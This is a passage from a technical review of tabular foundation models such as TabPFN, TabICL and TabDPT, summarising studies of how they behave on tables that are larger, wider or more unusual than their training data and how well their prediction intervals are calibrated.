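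More training does little to make the networks agree. Hülskamp and colleagues trained small versions of TabICLv2 on increasing numbers of generated datasets and tested them on TabArena's real tables. The error due to limited training data kept falling, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of datasets. But beyond about 10,000 datasets, the rate at which two networks predicted different classes fell only from 9.1% to 7.6%. Increasing the network size from 1.5 million to 9 million parameters also helped only modestly, reducing the rate from 7.5% to 5.9%.

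Because the networks disagree, ensembling them improves predictions. On 30 TabArena classification datasets, averaging four to eight networks improved the log-probability score by 1.7–3.1% over the average member at 1,000 context rows. At 10,000 rows, about ten times the largest training table, the gain was 1.8–2.8%. At 1,000 rows, an ensemble of networks of one size roughly matched a single network of the next size up. At full scale, an ensemble of eight 27.5-million-parameter networks beat its average member on all 38 classification and all 13 regression datasets in TabArena.

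If pretraining doesn't constrain networks outside the prior's support, their predictions should differ more there. Hülskamp and colleagues compared 30 TabArena datasets within the generator's limits on rows, features and classes with 38 BeyondArena datasets that exceeded at least one limit or had test rows from a later period or a different group than the training rows. The median divergence between the networks' predictions was about four times as large on the BeyondArena datasets (0.0043 against 0.0011 nats). The median rate at which the networks predicted different classes was 2.2% on BeyondArena and 1.0% on TabArena, but this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

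The direction of the result fits the theory, but the comparison doesn't adjust for how hard the datasets are. A difficult dataset has many rows near the class boundary, and networks disagree on such rows even when the dataset is within the prior. Anyone who wants to use disagreement as a warning sign has to separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of being outside the prior.

### Early probes of TabPFN v1

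McCarter (2025), in *What exactly has TabPFN learned to do?*, tested TabPFN v1 on unfamiliar data by giving it tiny datasets and plotting the output. In the simplest test, the context held one red point at −1 and one green point at +1. The predicted probability of green had a small wiggle between the points and moved back towards 50% far beyond them, whereas one might expect it to rise smoothly from left to right. The wiggle mostly disappeared when McCarter averaged predictions over reordered features and class labels.

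Copying both points 64 times had no visible effect. Exact inference would normally treat 64 identical labels as much stronger evidence than one. But a transformer combines information across rows through attention, which computes weighted averages, and an average stays the same if every row appears 64 times. This looks like the same weakness that made the coin-flip network fail, and it has little to do with what the prior contains.

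Copying only the red point did change the predictions. Red became more probable on the left, as it should, but green, strangely, became more probable on the right. McCarter could not tell whether this was the best response under the training prior or an artefact of the network.

TabPFN v1 also failed to pick up periodic patterns. When the classes alternated along the line, its predictions moved closer to 50% as the number of cycles grew. McCarter calls this suboptimal, which is true for someone who recognizes the pattern. But if the v1 prior contained almost no periodic rules, exact inference would also have treated the alternation as noise, and 50% would be the correct prediction under that prior.

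TabPFN did well on some unfamiliar data. McCarter tested v1 on a cancer dataset with 57 samples and 22,283 gene-expression features. Because v1 was designed for at most 100 features, it had to work on subsets of these. With no tuning for any method, TabPFN clearly beat a support vector classifier and boosted trees, and it nearly matched logistic regression.

The 2025 version of the paper adds tests of TabPFN v2, whose curves on the tiny datasets were bumpier than those of v1. But v2 could approximately learn parity, where the label depends on whether a row has an odd or even number of ones. With ten binary features and 127 of the 1,024 possible rows as context, it predicted parity with over 99% accuracy. Parity is hard to learn from examples because changing any single feature flips the label. It is unclear whether the v2 prior contains anything like parity, so this may or may not be generalisation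 beyond the prior.

### Generalising beyond the training tasks

The evidence is clearer for linear regression, where researchers know which tasks the training data contained and can compute the exact Bayesian answer. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on a fixed list of tasks. Each task was a set of eight slopes, drawn once from a normal distribution and reused in many training datasets. They compared the networks with exact inference under two priors. One prior contained only the listed tasks. The other was the full normal distribution, for which exact inference is ridge regression, a standard method that shrinks slopes towards zero.

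With up to 64 tasks on the list, the networks behaved like exact inference over the list and did poorly on new tasks. With longer lists, they moved towards ridge regression. More training brought the networks closer to exact inference over the list when the number of tasks was below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768, and closer to ridge regression when it was above. Above the threshold, they predicted new tasks much better than exact inference over the list could, but had a slightly higher loss on the listed tasks.

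A likely reason is that the general method is simpler to learn than a long list. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (Cagnetta and Christensen, 2026) works this out for a toy model of text in which each document uses one of a fixed set of word distributions. The amount of training data needed for the general method to appear doesn't depend on the number of distributions. The specialised method appears only once the training words outnumber the parameters needed to describe all the distributions, and performance on new distributions then gets worse. The theory implies that specialisation always happens eventually unless something limits the network or its training, so the threshold that Raventós and colleagues found might reflect such a limit.

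A PFN's generator can produce unlimited new tasks, so the network has no finite list to memorise. This should help with tasks that fall between those seen in training. There is less evidence that it helps with off-support data, because the new tasks in these experiments came from the same distribution as the training tasks.

*When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (Goddard, Smith and colleagues, 2025) came closer to that case by leaving a whole region of tasks out of training. Each task was a set of ten slopes, treated as a direction in ten-dimensional space. The networks trained only on directions within a certain angle of a fixed one, a region called a cap. When the cap was narrow, they failed outside it. Once it reached about 120°, they had low error in all directions, including nearly opposite ones. With noisy labels, the change came at about 135°, and the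 number of layers made no difference.

A target 175° from the centre of a 120° cap gives a concrete case of negative off-support error. The nearest training task is 55° away, and predicting with it would give a mean squared error of 0.85, when the labels have a variance of only 1. Exact inference is limited to tasks in the cap, however much data it gets. The networks did far better because they had learned something close to ordinary least squares, which works for any direction.

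However, the result is less dramatic than the angle suggests. In ten dimensions, a 120° cap contains about 94% of all directions, so the networks were filling in only the remaining 6% or so. In three dimensions, where the threshold was about the same, the cap contains 75%.

*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Xu et al., 2026) studies a simplified one-layer transformer whose training tasks came from a few groups of directions. It proves that, with long contexts, the transformer can solve any task that combines those directions, even one that had probability zero in training. But if new tasks lie at an angle $\theta$ to the space those directions span, an error of $q\sin^2\theta$ remains, where $q$ is the number of dimensions in that space. At 90° the network does no better than always predicting zero. A larger transformer showed the same pattern in experiments.

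An ordinary transformer probably won't handle a new task just because the task is a combination of training tasks. The directions in even a narrow cap can be combined to give any other direction, yet the networks that Goddard and colleagues trained on narrow caps failed outside them. Goddard and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which transformers failed when the inputs followed a new distribution or the labels followed a new kind of function. In *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) also tested transformers on unfamiliar functions and found that the networks behaved as if they were choosing a function from the training family and fitting it to the context, which is close to what exact inference would do.

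Nobody knows the size or even the sign of the off-support error for tabular PFNs, and Hülskamp and colleagues list measuring it as an open problem. An SCM generator produces far more varied tasks than a cap of linear functions, and this variety should favour general methods over narrow ones. But the regression experiments relied on knowing how far a new task was from the training tasks, and there is no comparable measure of the distance between a hospital's records and an SCM prior.

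## What happens with more rows or columns than in training?

It is easier to tell whether a table's size is outside the training range than whether its task is. TabPFN v1 was trained on contexts of at most 1,023 rows. Extra rows are the simplest case in theory, because if the task is typical of the training prior, any failure must come from the network.

Extra columns are a more complicated case than extra rows. A table with 20,000 columns usually differs from one with 20 in more than size, because many of its columns are noise or near-copies of one another.

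### A fixed predictor with pre-tuned settings

TabPFN v1 kept improving when users gave it more than 1,000 rows, and Nagler tried to explain why. The theorem about exact inference can't account for this, because there is no reason to expect the network to approximate exact inference at sizes it never trained on. Nagler therefore sets aside the Bayesian interpretation and treats the network as an ordinary statistical method with settings chosen in advance. On this view, pretraining is a long search for settings that work well on tables from the prior.

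The error of such a method has two parts. Write $q$ for the predicted probability, $p_0$ for the true one, and take the expectation over all contexts of $n$ rows that the true task could have produced:

$$q(y \mid x, D) - p_0(y \mid x) = \underbrace{q(y \mid x, D) - \mathbb{E}_D[q(y \mid x, D)]}_{\text{variance}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D[q(y \mid x, D)] - p_0(y \mid x)}_{\text{bias}} .$$

Variance is the part of the error that depends on which rows happen to be in the table. Bias is the part that would remain after averaging over many such tables.

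One of Nagler's examples is a simple predictor whose variance and bias are easy to follow. It estimates a borrower's probability of default as the share of defaults among all past borrowers within a fixed distance. Pretraining would choose the distance that works best at the training sizes. On a larger table, more borrowers fall within that distance, so the variance shrinks, but the bias remains because the distance doesn't change. Suppose the true probability is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \sin x$ and the query is at the peak, where the probability is 1. If the rows are evenly spread and the distance is 1, the estimate approaches 0.92 instead of 1 as the table grows.

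A transformer gets the reduction in variance for free. Nagler proves that the variance part vanishes if replacing a single row changes the prediction by at most a constant times $n^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ above ½. Attention weights sum to one across the context, so each row's share shrinks as the table grows, and $\alpha$ is 1 whatever the network's weights are. (The proof is for one layer and bounded features. Nagler expects the result to carry over to deeper networks.)

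Bias is harder to remove. Nagler shows that if a predictor's bias vanishes for a rich set of tasks, then in large tables only the rows near the query can matter. Redrawing the labels of all the distant rows from another task in the set would not change the prediction. Ordinary attention gives more weight to rows that resemble the query, but distant rows always keep some influence, and the balance between near and distant rows doesn't shift as the table grows. So there is no reason to expect the bias to keep falling beyond the table sizes used in training.

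The requirement applies only to rich sets of tasks. Under the straight-line prior, distant rows are the most informative about the slope, so a predictor that ignored them would discard useful data.

### The simulation on TabPFN v1

Nagler checked these predictions on 500 simulated datasets. Each had five independent standard normal features, and the probability of class 1 was $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\sin(x_1 + \dots + x_5)$. TabPFN v1's variance fell in proportion to $1/n$, as predicted. Its squared bias fell until about 1,000 rows and then levelled off above zero.

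As a simple fix, Nagler also tried giving the network only the $k$ context rows nearest to each query. With five features, the rule for $k$ gives 22 neighbours for a table of 1,000 rows and 60 for one of 10,000. The bias then kept falling beyond 1,000 rows, but the variance was slightly higher.

The levelling-off happens almost exactly at the largest training size, which is good but not conclusive evidence that size is the cause. McCarter found that v1 handles periodic patterns badly, and the class probability here is a sine wave, so some of the remaining bias could come from the prior over tasks. The success of localisation fits that explanation too, because a small piece of a sine wave looks like a line.

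### What later models changed

These results describe a model from 2023, and its successors differ in the respects that Nagler's analysis singles out. One of Nagler's suggestions was to scale a network's settings with the size of the table, and TabPFN-3 does something similar. According to Prior Labs, its attention layers rescale the queries by a factor that depends on the number of rows, a technique from TabICLv2 that helps with tables longer than those in training. If the rescaling sharpens attention as the number of rows grows, it works like a narrowing window. TabPFN-3 also classifies a new row by a weighted vote of the context labels, giving the most similar rows the largest weights.

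Models without this change still do less well against other methods on long tables. In *TABSWIFT*, Liu and Ye (2026) trained TabSwift, a PFN with plain attention between rows, mostly on tables of up to 2,000 rows and then briefly on tables of up to 20,000. For the TALENT benchmark's classification datasets with more than 20,000 training rows, they list the average ranks of eight methods from a larger comparison. Three neural networks trained separately on each dataset ranked best, between 9.3 and 11.7, followed by TabSwift at 12.3 and TabICL at 12.6. TabPFN v2 came last at 16.6, just behind two kinds of boosted trees.

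All of these tables had at least 20,000 rows, and Prior Labs recommends TabPFN v2 for up to 10,000. But ranks only compare models, so TabPFN v2 may well have kept improving with more rows while its rivals, which fit their weights to each table, improved faster. That would be consistent with a predictor whose variance falls with more rows but whose bias doesn't.

Computation and memory set a separate limit on table size. In TabPFN-2.5, the computation for attention between rows grows with the number of features times the square of the number of rows. TabPFN-3 first condenses each row into a single vector, so this computation no longer depends on the number of features, and it processes the rows in chunks to save memory. A table of a million rows then fits on one H100 GPU. Some of the row limits on older models were therefore partly due to hardware, and are weak evidence of how good the predictions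 would have been on larger tables.

### Thousands of columns

The clearest failure on wide tables comes from cancer research. *TabPFN-Wide* (Kolberg, Kreuer and colleagues, 2025) tested how well TabPFN v2 predicts cancer subtypes from molecular measurements of 247 to 440 patients. Each patient had more than 14,000 features, and v2's stated limit is 500. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The two TabPFN-Wide columns show results for versions of v2 that the researchers trained further on artificial tables with up to 1,500 or 5,000 features.

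| Cancer | Features | TabPFN v2 | TabPFN-Wide (1,500) | TabPFN-Wide (5,000) | TabICL | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 18,206 | 0.733 | 0.951 | 0.971 | 0.937 | 0.967 |
| Colon | 17,261 | 0.710 | 0.925 | 0.954 | 0.828 | 0.911 |
| Glioblastoma | 18,614 | 0.794 | 0.941 | 0.962 | 0.898 | 0.954 |
| Low-grade glioma | 14,260 | 0.973 | 0.988 | 0.988 | 0.973 | 0.986 |
| Ovarian | 14,229 | 0.836 | 0.987 | 0.981 | 0.883 | 0.974 |

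v2 did much worse than a random forest, a standard method that needs no pretraining, on every dataset except low-grade glioma. The number of columns was at least part of the problem. v2 did better when Kolberg and colleagues merged similar features to give the same datasets fewer columns, and it got worse again as they allowed more features.

They blame too little exposure to wide tables in pretraining, not a lack of network capacity. To fix this, they continued pretraining from v2's finished weights for 10,000 more steps on artificial tables. Since v2's generator isn't public, they used TabICL's to make tables with 40 to 400 rows and 50 to 350 features. They then added columns until each table had the desired width. Each new numerical column was a random mixture of a few existing columns plus noise, and new categorical columns copied their values from existing ones.

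The resulting model beat the random forest on all five cancer datasets when its training tables had up to 5,000 features. It also did as well as v2 on 21 ordinary TabArena datasets, so training on wide tables had not made it worse on narrow ones. Because the architecture was the same throughout, v2's poor scores must be due to its training.

It is less certain that v2 has problems with wide tables because its training tables were too narrow. When trained on at most 1,500 columns, the improved network matched the random forest's average score on test tables about ten times as wide, and raising the training limit from 5,000 to 8,000 columns made little difference. v2 probably lacked practice with large numbers of redundant and noisy columns, which the widening step adds along with the extra width.

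Further training doesn't always work either. Kolberg and colleagues tried the same approach on TabICL, and its performance didn't improve even on the training task. They leave open whether the cause was the architecture or the artificial tables. In a test on simulated genetic data, the researchers kept the variants that caused a trait fixed and added more and more irrelevant ones. TabICL soon did little better than guessing, while TabPFN-Wide and XGBoost, a boosted-tree method, lost the least accuracy.

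### Columns that carry no information

Wide tables often have both many columns and a large share of useless ones. In *Architecture Alignment with Sparse Priors in Tabular Foundation Models*, Zhao, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) studied the useless columns, mostly at widths that the models officially support. They added up to seven useless columns for every original one in regression datasets. For 350 artificial tasks with five relevant features, they added columns of random numbers. For 42 real datasets, they added copies of the original columns with the values shuffled across rows, which preserved each column's distribution but removed its connection to the label.

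The next table shows how much the median $R^2$, the share of label variance that the predictions explain, fell at the highest dose.

| Model | Artificial tasks | Real datasets |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN v2 | 0.0008 | 0.0014 |
| TabPFN-2.5 | −0.0002 | 0.0011 |
| TabPFN-3 | 0.0014 | 0.0017 |
| TabICLv2 | 0.0021 | 0.0026 |
| TabDPT 1.0 | 0.1466 | 0.1205 |
| TabDPT 1.2 | 0.0370 | 0.0713 |
| TabDPT 1.3 | 0.0089 | 0.0619 |

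The extra columns hardly affected the TabPFN models or TabICLv2, except that TabICLv2 lost noticeably more performance on the smallest artificial datasets. TabDPT has improved from version to version, but on real data its latest release still lost over forty times as much as TabPFN v2. Its predictions also depended more on the useless columns. Shuffling one of them among the query rows moved TabDPT 1.2's predictions on real data more than 8.5 times as far as TabPFN v2's.

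TabDPT differs from the others in both its training data, which consists of real tables, and its architecture. It turns each row into one vector at the start and then compares whole rows. TabPFN v2 keeps a separate representation for each cell, or small group of cells, and alternates between attention across rows and attention across features. To test whether this architectural difference matters by itself, Zhao and colleagues trained small networks of both kinds on identical priors.

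The priors were linear, with $d$ features of which only $k$ affected the label. For uncorrelated features, the best estimate of feature $j$'s coefficient has a simple form:

$$\mathbb{E}[\beta_j \mid D] = \lambda_k \, q_j \, c_j .$$

Here $c_j$ is the average product of the feature and the label over the context rows, $\lambda_k$ is a fixed shrinkage factor, and $q_j$ is the probability, given the context, that the feature matters. If every feature matters, each $q_j$ is 1 and the same rule applies to all of them. If only a few do, the network has to infer from the context which features to keep, and these differ from table to table.

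When one of ten features mattered, the row-based network's error relative to the exact answer was larger than the alternating network's by 0.34, as a fraction of the exact predictions' mean square. The difference rose to 0.63 when one of twenty features mattered, and nearly disappeared when every feature mattered. With ten features, about 98% of the difference in the sparse cases came from wrong coefficients.

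The test tasks came from the training prior, so this is amortization error rather than the effect of a wrong prior or an unfamiliar table size. The architecture determines how large the error is. A deep row-based network could in principle learn to select features, and Zhao and colleagues claim only that keeping features separate makes this easier. TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2 condense rows into vectors only after processing the features, which may be why they handle useless columns about as well as v2.

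### Why the same model fails and succeeds on wide tables

TabPFN v2 can do well on tables with thousands of columns, despite its poor scores on the cancer data. Liu and Ye compared four methods on nine datasets with 2,420 to 19,993 features. TabPFN v2 had the best average rank, 1.8, followed by TabSwift at 2.1, TabICL at 2.9 and XGBoost at 3.2. It beat XGBoost on seven of the nine datasets, including the widest, where it scored 0.71 and XGBoost scored 0.66.

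The likely explanation is that Kolberg and colleagues switched off ensembling and fed all the features to v2 at once. In normal use, as Zhao and colleagues describe, the software averages several predictions, and above 500 features it bases each one on only a sample of the columns. The network then receives a number of columns within the range it was trained on.

This avoids one loss and risks another. Liu and Ye used an ensemble of four. If each member received 500 columns, then at most 2,000 of the 19,993 columns in the widest dataset played any part in the result. That is harmless if thousands of columns carry overlapping information, as gene measurements often do. If the signal sits in a single column, the chance of including it is about one in ten. (Subsampling doesn't explain v2's resistance to useless columns, however, since almost all of the tables in that test were narrow enough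 for v2 to use in full.)

Spectroscopy data also suggest that overlap between columns matters more than their number. *RamanBench* (Koddenbrock, Lange et al., 2026) compared 28 models on 77 datasets of Raman spectra, which record how a material scatters laser light. The median dataset has 1,901 features and 235 spectra. Pretrained tabular models led in both classification and regression, even though several datasets exceeded their recommended limits. They also remained competitive in a separate test of the effect of exceeding those limits.

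The researchers also found that switching to the best model for each dataset would remove, on average, 19% of TabPFN-2.5's error, 27% of TabICLv2's, 31% of TabPFN v2's and more than 40% of every other model's, including networks designed specifically for Raman spectra. Neighbouring points in a spectrum are strongly correlated, so 1,901 columns contain far fewer than 1,901 independent pieces of information. A table of unrelated genetic variants with the same dimensions would be a much harder test.

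### TabPFN-3 on large and wide tables

TabPFN-3 generally performs well on large tables, so it is no longer true that all PFNs fail on them. Prior Labs tested it on 13 datasets with 100,000 to 1 million training rows and up to 200 features. In a single pass, it outperformed boosted trees tuned for eight hours. Prior Labs chose those datasets itself, but TabPFN-3 also ranked first on 14 datasets of more than 100,000 rows from the public TALENT benchmark.

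Only four of Prior Labs' datasets reach a million rows. On these, the company varied the training size from 100,000 rows upwards, and TabPFN-3 had the highest score at every size. The score is relative to the other methods, so we can't tell from it whether TabPFN-3's own bias keeps falling or levels off as v1's did. Repeating Nagler's simulation on TabPFN-3 would be an easy way to find out.

There is less evidence on wide tables. Prior Labs' test set for tables with many features and few rows has six datasets, mostly biomedical, with 100 to 320 samples each. TabPFN-3 still samples columns for its ensemble, but it now rotates through them so that every column appears in at least one member. Above 100,000 rows, it instead uses a quick tree model to pick the most informative columns. This makes it less likely to lose a single informative column by chance, though the tree model might not select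 a column that matters only in combination with others.

Tables that are both long and wide remain a weakness. The architecture condenses each row into a vector of fixed size so that a million rows can fit into memory, but Prior Labs acknowledges that this can become a bottleneck when rows and features are both very numerous. Its recommended limits therefore allow fewer features as the number of rows grows. Even TabPFN-3.5 performs worse than tuned conventional models on some large datasets.

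## Are the predictions overconfident when the network extrapolates?

Poor accuracy on an unfamiliar table does limited harm if the network's predicted uncertainty grows along with its errors. The common worry is that a network with the wrong prior will make confident errors instead. Theory doesn't settle whether this happens. Exact inference can put nearly all the probability on a false task, but the resulting predictions may be either underconfident or overconfident, as the coin example showed.

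Suppose a network predicts that a house will sell for 300,000 euros, with a 95% interval from 250,000 to 350,000, and the house sells for 340,000. The point prediction was off by 40,000 euros, but the interval contained the price. An interval from 295,000 to 305,000 would have been too narrow to contain the price. An interval from zero to two million would have been too wide to help the seller, since it would contain almost any price.

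Researchers check whether a network's intervals generally have the right width by measuring coverage, the share of labels that fall inside the intervals, over many predictions. If 95% intervals contain only 70% of the labels, the network is overconfident. Widening every interval raises coverage, so coverage means little without the average width.

### From bins to intervals

For a numerical label, TabPFN-3 outputs a probability for each of about 5,000 fixed bins. Park, Park and Chang (2026), in *Conformal Prediction and Conditional Coverage for Tabular Foundation Models*, divide each probability by the width of its bin to get a density, which looks like a very fine histogram. The 95% interval runs from the label value where the cumulative probability reaches 2.5% to the value where it reaches 97.5%. It can be lopsided, because the histogram need not be bell-shaped. TabICLv2 instead predicts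 999 quantiles at evenly spaced probability levels, so the 25th and 975th are the ends of its 95% interval.

The outermost bins matter for extrapolation because a histogram that ended there would give no probability to labels beyond them. *PFNs4BO* (2023) describes the usual remedy of replacing the first and last bins with half of a normal curve each, so that some probability extends indefinitely in both directions.

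These intervals are for a new label, including its noise, so they look too wide if read as intervals for the underlying average. In *Can Tabular Foundation Models Amortize Statistical Inference?* (2026), TabPFN-3's 90% intervals contained the average 94% to 99% of the time. The extra width is not a fault in the network, since predicting a label is harder than estimating an average.

### Coverage on ordinary test rows

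Coverage is good when the test rows are a random sample from the same table as the training rows. In *TabReliBench*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested pretrained tabular models, including four versions of TabPFN, on 81 regression datasets with up to 5,000 training rows. The models' 90% intervals typically contained close to 90% of the labels and were narrower than those of conventional methods. TabPFN-2.5 and TabPFN-3 fell slightly short of 90%.

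Average coverage over a whole table can hide poor coverage in part of it, so the researchers also searched each table for a slice of the feature space with poor coverage, then measured coverage there on fresh rows. Every method had worse coverage in these slices than overall, though the difference was small for TabPFN-3.5. In regression, accurate predictions did not reliably indicate good calibration. Coverage errors were more closely related to table size and tended to be larger when a table had few rows per feature.

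*Benchmarking Tabular Foundation Models for Conditional Density Estimation in Regression* (Izbicki and Rodrigues, 2026) scored the whole predicted distribution on 39 real datasets. With 1,000 training rows, a pretrained model had the best density score on 36 of them. In a separate test on galaxies, TabPFN with 50,000 examples predicted the distribution of redshifts better than any rival trained on 500,000.

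The TabPFN models ranked lower for calibration on larger tables. On tables with 5,000 rows or more, they came only seventh to ninth, and a small neural network trained separately on each dataset usually came first. Accuracy follows a similar pattern, with methods that fit their weights to the data catching up as the number of rows grows.

A network can be mildly overconfident even within the range of its context if the function is difficult. When Park and colleagues tested TabPFN-3 on a rapid sine wave with skewed noise, its prediction regions had to contain about 96.8% of the stated probability to cover 95% of the labels. Much larger discrepancies appear once the queries leave the range of the context.

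### Following the trend without finding the rule

*TabularMath* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests extrapolation with 114 calculations whose answers contain no noise. The calculations come from 100 grade-school word problems in the GSM8K collection and 14 problems from the AIME mathematics competition. A language model turned each problem into a program that varies the numbers and computes the answer. Running the program gives a table with the inputs as columns and the answer as the label. One illustrative rule computes a final price from a base price, a discount and a tax rate.

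In the main comparison, each table has 128 rows, with 102 for context and 26 as queries. For the extrapolation test, the queries are the rows with the largest 20% of answers. Nearly all of them (96.2% for the GSM8K tables) have an answer above every answer in the context, but 82.3% have all their original inputs within the context's range. The larger answers therefore come mostly from combinations of inputs that are individually within range.

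Cheng and colleagues report both $R^2$ and exact accuracy, the share of predictions that round to the right whole number. The two can differ greatly. If the labels have a standard deviation of 50 and every prediction is too high by 1, $R^2$ is 0.9996 but exact accuracy is zero.

The table shows results for the GSM8K problems. "Solved" is the number of problems, out of 100, in which a method got all the large answers right.

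| Method | Exact accuracy, random queries | Exact accuracy, largest answers | Median $R^2$, largest answers | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-2.5 | 39.5% | 7.8% | 0.76 | 2 |
| TabPFN v2 | 25.3% | 3.8% | −1.34 | 0 |
| XGBoost | 5.2% | 0.0% | −4.06 | 0 |
| Quadratic regression | 42.0% | 38.0% | 0.94 | 34 |
| Symbolic regression (PySR) | 81.9% | 76.1% | 1.00 | 72 |

XGBoost could not get the largest answers right, because an ensemble of trees can't predict a value above its largest training label. TabPFN-2.5 can, and it followed the upward trend fairly well, but in 70 of the 100 problems it got no large answer exactly right.

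Missing information can't explain this, because the inputs fully determine each answer and 102 rows were enough for symbolic regression to solve 72 problems. Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits the numbers. Simpler methods also succeeded when their form matched the problem's formula. In the 14 linear problems, linear regression got every large answer right, while TabPFN-2.5 averaged 33.5%. In the 11 problems that only multiply or divide, linear regression on logarithms also got them all right, while TabPFN-2.5 scored 0.3%.

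A shortage of rows doesn't explain the network's errors on the largest answers either. Going from 128 to 2,048 rows raised TabPFN-2.5's exact accuracy by 22.5 percentage points on random queries, but by only 0.4 points on the largest answers.

The remaining difference is in what each method assumes. PySR builds its formulas from the four arithmetic operations, rounding down and absolute values, which is close to how people write such puzzles. An SCM prior spreads its probability over a very wide range of random functions, many of which can pass near the 102 context points and then level off or bend away above them. If the exact formula had a reasonable weight in the prior, exact inference would soon find it, because each noise-free row rules out most of the other functions. The network's predictions don't improve with more rows, which suggests that the prior gives such formulas little or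 no weight.

The network may be partly responsible, however. An SCM generator should produce many nearly linear tasks, yet TabPFN-2.5 missed two thirds of the large answers in the linear problems. The comparison also isn't quite equal. TabPFN received columns derived from the inputs, such as logarithms and remainders, which brought the average to 45 features, while the formula-based methods used only the original inputs. Choosing the queries by their labels also puts an artificial ceiling on the labels in the context. If a network has trained mostly on context and query rows from the same distribution, it is reasonable for it to predict query labels below that ceiling.

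TabularMath scores only point predictions, so a network that missed every answer but gave suitably wide intervals would get the same score as one that made the same errors with narrow intervals.

### Wide intervals around bad predictions

Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models*, did examine the intervals, by comparing TabPFN-2.5 with Gaussian processes on engineering test functions and two real datasets. They scored each 95% interval, running from $L$ to $U$, by

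$$S = (U - L) + 40 \times (\text{distance by which the label falls outside}).$$

A lower score is better. The first term increases with the interval's width, and the second is proportional to the size of the miss. The researchers averaged the scores and divided by the standard deviation of the labels. They report the two terms separately, which shows whether a bad score comes from wide intervals or overconfident ones.

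As a rough standard for comparison, the last two columns below give the width and miss penalty of perfectly calibrated 95% intervals for a model whose errors are normally distributed and equally large everywhere. The width is 3.92 times the root-mean-square error, and the miss penalty is 0.76 times that error. The function results are for the lower of two noise levels, and all measured figures are medians over 20 runs.

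| Problem | Rows | Model | Relative error | Width | Miss penalty | Calibrated width | Calibrated penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Griewank | 100 | TabPFN-2.5 | 0.512 | 2.270 | 0.190 | 2.01 | 0.39 |
| Griewank | 100 | Gaussian process | 0.011 | 0.111 | 0.000 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Buckling | 40 | TabPFN-2.5 | 0.419 | 0.655 | 0.001 | 1.64 | 0.32 |
| Buckling | 40 | Gaussian process | 0.174 | 0.044 | 1.523 | 0.68 | 0.13 |
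| Elevators (real) | 720 | TabPFN-2.5 | 0.288 | 1.029 | 0.297 | 1.13 | 0.22 |
| Elevators (real) | 720 | Gaussian process | 0.324 | 1.245 | 0.413 | 1.27 | 0.24 |

The ten-input Griewank function is a smooth bowl covered in ripples. TabPFN-2.5's error on it was more than 40 times the Gaussian process's, so its prior evidently suited the function much less well. But its intervals were a little wider than necessary for errors of that size, and the miss penalty was half the calibrated value. With 400 rows, TabPFN-2.5's error fell to 0.100 and its average interval width to 0.444, so the intervals shrank roughly in proportion to the errors.

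On the buckling problem, the Gaussian process was the overconfident model. Its error was less than half of TabPFN-2.5's, but its intervals were about fifteen times too narrow. Almost no values fell outside TabPFN-2.5's intervals. These were narrower than the rough standard because the model's errors were uneven, and the wide intervals must have been where the errors were large. At the higher noise level, the two models had similar errors (0.323 for TabPFN-2.5 and 0.304 for the Gaussian process), but the miss penalty was 0.037 for TabPFN-2.5 and 3.181 for the Gaussian process. The Gaussian process improved with more data, and at 160 rows it had the better total score at both noise levels.

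These results contradict the simple claim that a badly fitting prior makes a model overconfident, but they don't show that TabPFN is always cautious. On the real Elevators data, its intervals were slightly narrower than the rough standard and its miss penalty was higher. The Gaussian processes also ran on the default settings of the researchers' own software. A Gaussian process's kernel encodes its prior, and a different kernel greatly improved the results on two other functions.

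A likely reason for the wide intervals is that many SCM tasks contain unexplained variation, so the network can treat a pattern it can't recognise as a simple rule plus a lot of noise. *On the Brittleness of Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Gaussian Process Hyperparameter Optimization* (2026) plots an example of this. Given 20 noise-free points from a rapidly oscillating function, TabPFN predicts a flattened curve with an interval that covers much of the range of the labels. In McCarter's tests, TabPFN v1 responded to periodic patterns in much the same way.

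This protection depends on having context rows from the same region as the queries. In Johnson and colleagues' tests on the functions, both came from the same region, so the context rows showed how badly a simple rule fitted. When a query lies outside the context's region, no context row can show how badly the rule fits there.

### Coverage outside the range of the context

There are few direct measurements of coverage under extrapolation. The clearest come from *TabPFN* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2025), which tested TabPFN v2 on four functions of a single feature. The context had 11 or 31 evenly spaced points between −1 and 1, with noise of standard deviation 0.1, and the queries ran from −4.5 to 4.5. Within the range of the context, TabPFN's 95% intervals contained between 93.5% and 99.3% of the labels. The table shows the results outside that range, averaged over 100 simulated datasets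 for each function and context size.

| Function | Context rows | TabPFN coverage | TabPFN width | Gaussian process coverage | Gaussian process width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 11 | 93% | 5.1 | 56% | 2.4 |
| Linear | 31 | 98% | 5.9 | 72% | 2.0 |
| Quadratic | 11 | 43% | 8.5 | 4% | 0.8 |
| Quadratic | 31 | 68% | 11.9 | 8% | 1.9 |
| Step | 11 | 100% | 3.4 | 94% | 2.3 |
| Step | 31 | 100% | 3.8 | 100% | 2.4 |
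| Piecewise linear | 11 | 100% | 2.5 | 30% | 0.4 |
| Piecewise linear | 31 | 100% | 5.0 | 53% | 0.9 |

If we knew the function, an interval 0.39 wide would be enough to account for the noise. All of TabPFN's intervals are much wider than that, but on the quadratic function they are still too narrow.

The point predictions explain much of this. Beyond the last context point, TabPFN v2 predicts roughly the last observed level. A step function stays level, so the prediction is right and the interval is about ten times wider than necessary. A quadratic climbs to about 20 at the edge of the test range, so a level prediction is far off there. If the misses all lie at the far ends, which seems likely, 43% coverage means that the intervals contained the curve only out to about 2.5 in each direction, or about 3.4 with 31 rows.

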